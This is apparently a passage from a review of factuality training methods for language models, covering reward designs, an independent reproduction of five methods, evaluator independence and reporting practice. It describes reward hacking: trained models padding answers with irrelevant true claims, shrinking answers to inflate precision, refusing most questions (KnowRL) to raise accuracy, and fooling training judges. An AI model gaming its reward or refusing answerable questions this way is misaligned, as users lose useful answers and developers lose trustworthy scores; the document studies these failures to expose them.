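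*From Refuse to Richness*, a later study by Wang and colleagues, adds the other terms to a binary score. One version rewards only answers in which every sentence is supported. Another adds detail and relevance terms like FactGRPO's, each with a weight of 0.1. A third gives a weight of 0.5 to the binary score, 0.4 to coverage of a checklist of required content and 0.1 to relevance. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, in percent. The first two columns average three of the four factual benchmarks.

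| Reward | Fully supported answers | Checklist coverage | Creative writing wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 48 | 20.8 |
| Binary support | 55 | 43 | 10.8 |
| Binary support, detail, relevance | 41 | 55 | 20.6 |
| Binary support, checklist, relevance | 36 | 65 | 29.2 |

The averages leave out biographies written without documents. For those, coverage was 39% for the untrained model but below 5% for every trained model, even the one rewarded only for coverage. This suggests that the scoring was inconsistent.

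For this model, the extra terms restored the lost content and writing quality but removed about half of the gain in support. They did not prevent losses in a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. With or without them, its claims per answer fell from 19.4 to about 9 and its coverage fell from 36% to about 20%. The paper's main table and appendix swap the two versions' figures, so it is unclear which did worse. The checklist version kept 17.8 claims per answer and raised coverage to 46%.

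The settings listed for these runs include no KL coefficient, and the team had removed the KL penalty in its earlier work. If the team removed it here too, the binary reward lacked the safeguard that Binary RAR relies on, and its losses are weak evidence about Binary RAR itself.

The evidence therefore favors a binary score over a continuous precision score used alone, as long as the starting model passes often enough to learn from and the KL penalty is strong enough to prevent very short answers. Whether a binary score does better than a composite is still unsettled. To test this, researchers would need to train models with and without the composite's added terms, keeping the verifier, documents and KL penalty the same, and compare the results on a measure of relevance that neither reward used in training.

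## Judging the trained model with independent evaluators

Gao and colleagues found that a training reward can keep rising after the answers have begun to get worse, so a trained model needs to be tested by a different evaluator. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) gives a newer example, in which the policy and the judge that supplied its reward each had 4 billion parameters. Between steps 320 and 460, the training judge's Elo rating of the policy rose from 1808 to 1972, while a separate reference judge's fell from 803 to 502. Only the directions of these changes are comparable. A developer who relied only on the training judge would have kept the later model. The reference judge is also a language model, so its ratings don't prove that people would have liked the later answers less.

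### Degrees of separation

Some studies use the same evaluator for training and testing. HARPO's hallucination rates came from the detector that supplied its reward. *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to check claims against Wikipedia, both to label the training data and to measure the result. This test can't detect errors that GPT-3.5 makes consistently, and Goodfire's evaluation with Gemini has the same weakness.

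A developer can keep the pipeline but change the model that runs it. Chen and colleagues at Meta did this for FactGRPO, testing with VeriScore's original, smaller models and a GPT-4o judge. These changes guard against the quirks of one model, but an answer padded with irrelevant facts still scores well on VeriScore in both training and testing. The model that verified claims in the test was also built on Llama 3, the same family as the policy and the training evaluator.

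Models from one family tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or family, because a judge accepts a wrong answer it would have given itself. Adding judges helps only a little, as with Afrin and Shihab's panels. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. A policy can also learn to mislead judges that weren't used in its training, as Liu and colleagues found with GPT-4.1.

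An evaluator is more independent of the reward if it uses a different method or different evidence. For example, a developer might check claims against an encyclopedia instead of search results, or measure a quality that the reward left out. Human review is the most independent, provided the reviewers see the evidence but not the automatic scores. Reviewers also make mistakes, but the model has had no chance to learn what those mistakes are.

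### Five methods and their rewards

Pratuat Amatya and three colleagues published *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* in October 2026. It is the first independent reproduction of FactGRPO, FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL and FAITH, five methods for making models more factual.

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) first trained a small Llama 2 model on biographies written by a copy of the same model that could look facts up. Those biographies had a FActScore (factual precision against Wikipedia) of 55.4, compared with 39.1 for the model's own, but the model trained on them scored only 35.7. This is probably because training on unfamiliar facts encourages hallucination, which is also the reason for FENCE's removal step. The FLAME method therefore trains the model on its own answers when a prompt asks for facts. It then applies DPO to two sets of pairs, one ranked by factual precision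 and the other by how well the answers follow instructions.

Lin and colleagues also tried choosing the factuality pairs by a composite reward, the instruction-following score (1 to 5) plus five times the precision (0 to 1). Compared with using precision alone, this barely changed the FActScore (45.1 against 44.9) and slightly lowered the win rate (50.1% against 51.7%).

FactAlign uses Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that needs a "good" or "bad" label for each output rather than pairs of outputs to compare. Huang and Chen apply it to single sentences as well as whole answers. A sentence is labeled good if the evidence supports all its claims, and an answer if its F1 exceeds 0.75. Full recall in this F1 requires 100 claims (K = 100), so the score strongly favors long answers. Training doubled the number of claims in Gemma-2B's answers, from 66.8 to 135.1, while precision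 rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%.

In *KnowRL*, a method for models that reason before answering short questions, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) use GRPO with the reward

reward = format (1 or −1) + answer (2 if right, 1 for a refusal, −1 if wrong) + share of supported facts in the reasoning

If the other terms are equal, an answer with probability p of being right earns 3p − 1 on average, so refusing is better whenever p is below two-thirds. On 300 questions from SimpleQA, one model's wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7% after training, while its refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. The model gave five right answers both before and after training, so the whole improvement came from more refusals.

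*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also trains on short questions. It asks the model each question six times and records whether any answer was right and whether all six meant the same thing. It then describes the result in the prompt and trains the model with PPO. A right answer earns 1, and a second term adds or subtracts up to 2 depending on the recorded result. In the published formula, this second term depends only on the question, so it can't favor one answer to a question over another. Another model then corrects the answers using Wikipedia passages.

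### Reproducing each method in its own set-up

Amatya and colleagues first rebuilt each method as closely as they could, using released code, data and models where these existed. None reproduced completely.

| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME: FActScore, standard training → FLAME | 42.3 → 47.9 | 51.6 → 54.2 |
| FLAME: win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
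| FactAlign, retrained: change in F1 | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model: accuracy on attempted questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO: precision on biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FAITH without retrieval: average change in precision | +1.2 | +0.3 |

FLAME still improved factuality, but by about half as much as the original study reported, and its answers became less helpful, which that study had not found. Substitute reward models and a substitute judge may explain part of the difference, because FLAME's reward models were never released and the original GPT-4 judge had been retired.

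The FactAlign run left out the general preference data that Huang and Chen had mixed into training. Their own ablation without that data also showed a slight loss, so most of the published gain seems to depend on mixing it in. The released FactAlign version of Llama-3-8B did beat its starting model by 2.7 points of F1, with 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones.

KnowRL's accuracy gain has been reproduced, but it is misleading because the measure excludes refusals. On 500 questions, the released model's refusals rose from 10.2% to 93.0%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its accuracy is 5.7% because it attempted only 35 questions. When Amatya and colleagues trained KnowRL themselves, the model refused nearly every question in four runs, which either used the learning rate in the released code or skipped the supervised training that should come first. A run with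 that training and the paper's lower learning rate kept refusals at about 0.2%. The same reward can therefore produce a model that refuses almost everything or almost nothing, depending on the training settings.

Most of FAITH's published gain seems to come from retrieval. The complete system gained about ten points, compared with 1.2 without the final correction step. The team could not rebuild that step because the data arrived too late. The reproduced model almost never refused to answer, even though its estimator classified 17% to 56% of the questions, depending on the test set, as unknown to the model.

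### The same model and the same tests

The team then trained Llama-3.1-8B with all five methods, using LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights trained while the model's original weights stay fixed. GPT-4o graded short answers to 1,000 SimpleQA questions and 817 TruthfulQA questions. VeriScore scored about 490 biographies and 250 answers to other factual requests (Alpaca-Fact). The table gives results in percent, except for the number of claims. The last column excludes irrelevant claims and uses a K of 20.

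| Training | TruthfulQA accuracy | Supported claims per biography | Biography precision | Biography F1, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 12.0 | 35.1 | 32.5 |
| FLAME | 42.4 | 10.6 | 33.8 | 32.4 |
| FactAlign | 43.5 | 11.7 | 34.3 | 32.6 |
| KnowRL | 40.3 | 11.3 | 28.1 | 29.1 |
| FactGRPO | 23.1 | 10.1 | 34.2 | 34.2 |
| FAITH | 17.0 | 0.4 | 37.4 | 3.6 |

Only two improvements over the untrained model were statistically significant. One was FactGRPO's gain of 1.7 points in the last column. The other was FAITH's gain in precision on biographies after the relevance filter, which is an artifact of short answers. FAITH's supervised examples were short answers to trivia questions, and training on them cut the average biography from 274 words to 3.

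FactGRPO's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 41.6% to 23.1%, partly because the share of questions it left unanswered rose from 10.8% to 36.8%. Its accuracy on the questions it did attempt also fell, from 46.6% to 36.6%. On SimpleQA, the model instead attempted more questions. Its right answers rose from 34 to 52, but the published rates imply that its wrong answers rose from 154 to 534.

These changes came mainly from supervised training, not from the composite reward. FactGRPO starts with supervised training on examples of long reasoning, and after that stage alone its accuracy on TruthfulQA was already 23.6%. For all the methods with a separate supervised stage, the later stage changed accuracy on short answers by at most 0.7 points and made no significant difference to long answers. The experiment therefore compares the supervised examples more than the rewards, and it provides little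 evidence about whether GRPO is better than DPO or KTO.

### Filler claims

A filler claim is supported by evidence but doesn't address the prompt. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a FactGRPO model generated a statement that it wasn't sure it had any information about him, followed by an explanation that garden designers consider the climate and soil, and the names of three famous designers. The precision term for this answer was 0.93 out of 1. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple in China, and the precision term was 0.84.

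Both answers came from a run that left out FactGRPO's relevance term by mistake. The team retrained with the term included, and the reward still rose with the number of filler claims, because a win on relevance adds so little to the reward.

Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking. The reward clearly allows it, but the untrained model already padded its answers, and their figures don't show that a short training run made it write much more filler. The relevance filter removed an average of 1.1 supported claims from each FactGRPO biography and 1.4 from each of the untrained model's. On Alpaca-Fact, it removed 4.4 of FactGRPO's supported claims (about a quarter) and 4.0 of the untrained model's (about a fifth). At least one filler claim appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, at the bottom of the 36% to 46% range for methods that write long answers.

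VeriScore also gives credit for repetition. One FactAlign biography stated twice, in almost the same words, that its subject was a community leader, and both statements counted as supported claims. In a FactGRPO biography of a singer, bare song titles also counted as supported claims.

### Scoring every method with every reward

If training works as intended, a method's outputs should score better on its own reward than the untrained model's. The team tested this by scoring each method's outputs with all five rewards. The table gives the difference from the untrained model, with an asterisk where it is significant. The rewards use different scales, so numbers are comparable only within a column. FAITH is missing because its outputs were too short to score fairly.

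| Outputs from | FLAME reward | FactAlign reward | KnowRL reward | FactGRPO reward | FAITH reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | −0.09* | −0.25* | +0.050* | 0 | +2.16 |
| FactAlign | −0.01 | +0.05* | +0.026 | 0 | +0.03 |
| KnowRL | −0.12* | +0.03 | +0.004 | 0 | −0.32 |
| FactGRPO | −0.40* | −2.24* | −0.349* | +1.028* | −3.97 |

Only FactAlign and FactGRPO significantly raised their own rewards. FactGRPO's large gain comes from formatting. Its reward gives −1 to any answer without marked sections for reasoning and the final answer, and no other method's outputs had these sections. FLAME's outputs scored worse than the untrained model's on FLAME's own reward, but better on KnowRL's.

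Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards measure length, format or brevity instead of factuality, and the disagreement between columns supports this. However, KnowRL's training barely changed its own reward, and FLAME's lowered it, so the results for these two methods don't show what would happen if their rewards rose. Their flat results on the common tests could reflect weak training as much as a badly designed reward.

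### How much the measurements move

Changes to the evaluation often had larger effects than the training methods. The next table shows how scores changed for exactly the same answers.

| Change in the evaluation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Exclude irrelevant claims | Precision falls by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact |
| Check biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search | Precision falls by about 20 points |
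| Raise K from 5 to 29 | F1 for the untrained model's biographies falls from 44.2 to 33.1 |
| Replace GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b as the judge | Up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels change |
| Leave out answers with no claims | FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact rises from 10.1% to 78.1% |

The first two rows exclude FAITH, whose answers were too short. KnowRL lowered precision on biographies by 7 points, while FLAME, FactAlign and FactGRPO each changed it by less than 1.5 points.

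These choices change the methods' ranking as well as their scores. On Alpaca-Fact, FactGRPO had the highest precision before the relevance filter, but afterward it tied with KnowRL for the lowest among the methods that write long answers. FactGRPO's precision on biographies was slightly below the untrained model's when claims were checked against web search, but significantly above it when they were checked against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported only about two-fifths of the claims that web search supported, which means many of the claims without Wikipedia support may be true.

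K is a median over all the models compared, so adding a model can change every other model's F1. The team fixed K at 20 for biographies, the median from an earlier set of models. Adding the second FactGRPO run raised the median to 23, and at that value FactGRPO's gain of 1.7 points was no longer significant.

Scores also vary between repeated runs on the same answers. Two VeriScore runs extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time. The drops for FactGRPO and FAITH on TruthfulQA are more robust, since both remained large when gpt-oss-120b replaced GPT-4o.

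### Checking the evaluator by hand

Two members of the team independently labelled 300 claims, 50 from each of the six models, without seeing the automatic labels. They judged whether the search results supported each claim and whether it was relevant to the prompt. They agreed about support on 78% of claims (kappa 0.50). Where they agreed, VeriScore's label matched theirs 84% of the time (kappa 0.65).

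VeriScore's errors were mostly in one direction. The annotators confirmed 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of its rejections. If those rates held for the biographies, a measured precision of 35% would correspond to about 57%:

0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.57

This correction is rough because it relies on claims that both annotators labelled the same way, which were probably the easier ones. It still suggests that the untrained model hallucinated much less than its score implies.

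The relevance filter had a similar bias. Where the annotators agreed, they confirmed 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. There is therefore probably less filler than the automatic labels indicate, and the drops of 4 to 15 points are upper limits. FactGRPO's one significant gain also depends on this filter.

An audit of this size can test an evaluator but can't rank the methods, because with 50 claims per method, the margin of error for the difference between two methods would be about 20 points. A useful comparison needs more answers. At the $4 per biography that Min and colleagues paid, checking 100 answers from the untrained model and 100 from the trained one would cost $800, a small sum compared with the cost of a training run like FactGRPO's.

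### What the reproduction leaves open

The reproduction doesn't refute FactGRPO's published result, because the training was much shorter. The team ran 400 steps, about a tenth of the original number, and trained a small adapter instead of all the model's weights. The average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. The gain in precision was 1.1 points for biographies and 2.8 points for Alpaca-Fact, about one-tenth of what the Meta team had reported.

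*Only Say What You Know* trained Llama-3.1-8B with a similar reward, which raised the model's F1 on biographies from 48.2 to 55.0 and also improved its results on the other four benchmarks. The same reward lowered Qwen3-4B's F1 on biographies from 35.3 to 32.0 and left Qwen3-8B's almost unchanged. VeriScore supplied both the reward and the test scores, so Llama's gain shows that training can raise VeriScore's F1, but it is weaker evidence that the answers became more factual.

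The common tests also put some of the other methods at a disadvantage. FLAME depends on training a model on its own answers, but here Llama-3.1-8B learned from answers written by people and by Llama-2-70B. KnowRL was designed for short questions with known answers, so the long-answer tests are outside its main purpose. Dong and colleagues present FAITH as a general method for factuality, so it is fairer to criticize it for its three-word biographies.

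Each method had only one training run on the common model, so the variation between runs is unknown. A small real gain could also fail to reach statistical significance. The study gives good reason to doubt that these methods work reliably with modest resources, but it doesn't establish what they would achieve with full training.

### What to report

A fuller set of results would show most of the problems above. Developers should report these results for the untrained model, the model after supervised training and the final model. Otherwise, readers may credit the reward with changes that came from the supervised examples.

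| Report | Failure it would expose |
|---|---|
| Precision together with the numbers of supported and unsupported claims | A model raises its precision by writing almost nothing, as FAITH did with three-word biographies. |
| Scores with and without irrelevant claims | A model fills its answer with true statements about something else, such as garden design in general. |
| Right, wrong and unanswered questions as shares of all questions | Accuracy rises because the model refuses more, as when KnowRL's right answers fell from nine to two. |
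| Win rate against the untrained model and against standard training | Factuality improves but the answers become less helpful, as in the reproduction of FLAME. |
| Tests of general skills and other answer formats | Training for long answers damages short ones, as with FactGRPO on TruthfulQA. |
| Scores from an evaluator with a different method, evidence source and model family | The policy has learned the training evaluator's errors, so its reward rises while other ratings fall. |
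| Human labels for a random sample of claims from each model | The evaluator is biased, as VeriScore was when it rejected many supported claims. |
| Results from several training runs with different random seeds | A lucky run looks like an improvement. Even scoring one unchanged model twice gave Amatya and colleagues F1 scores 1.5 points apart. |
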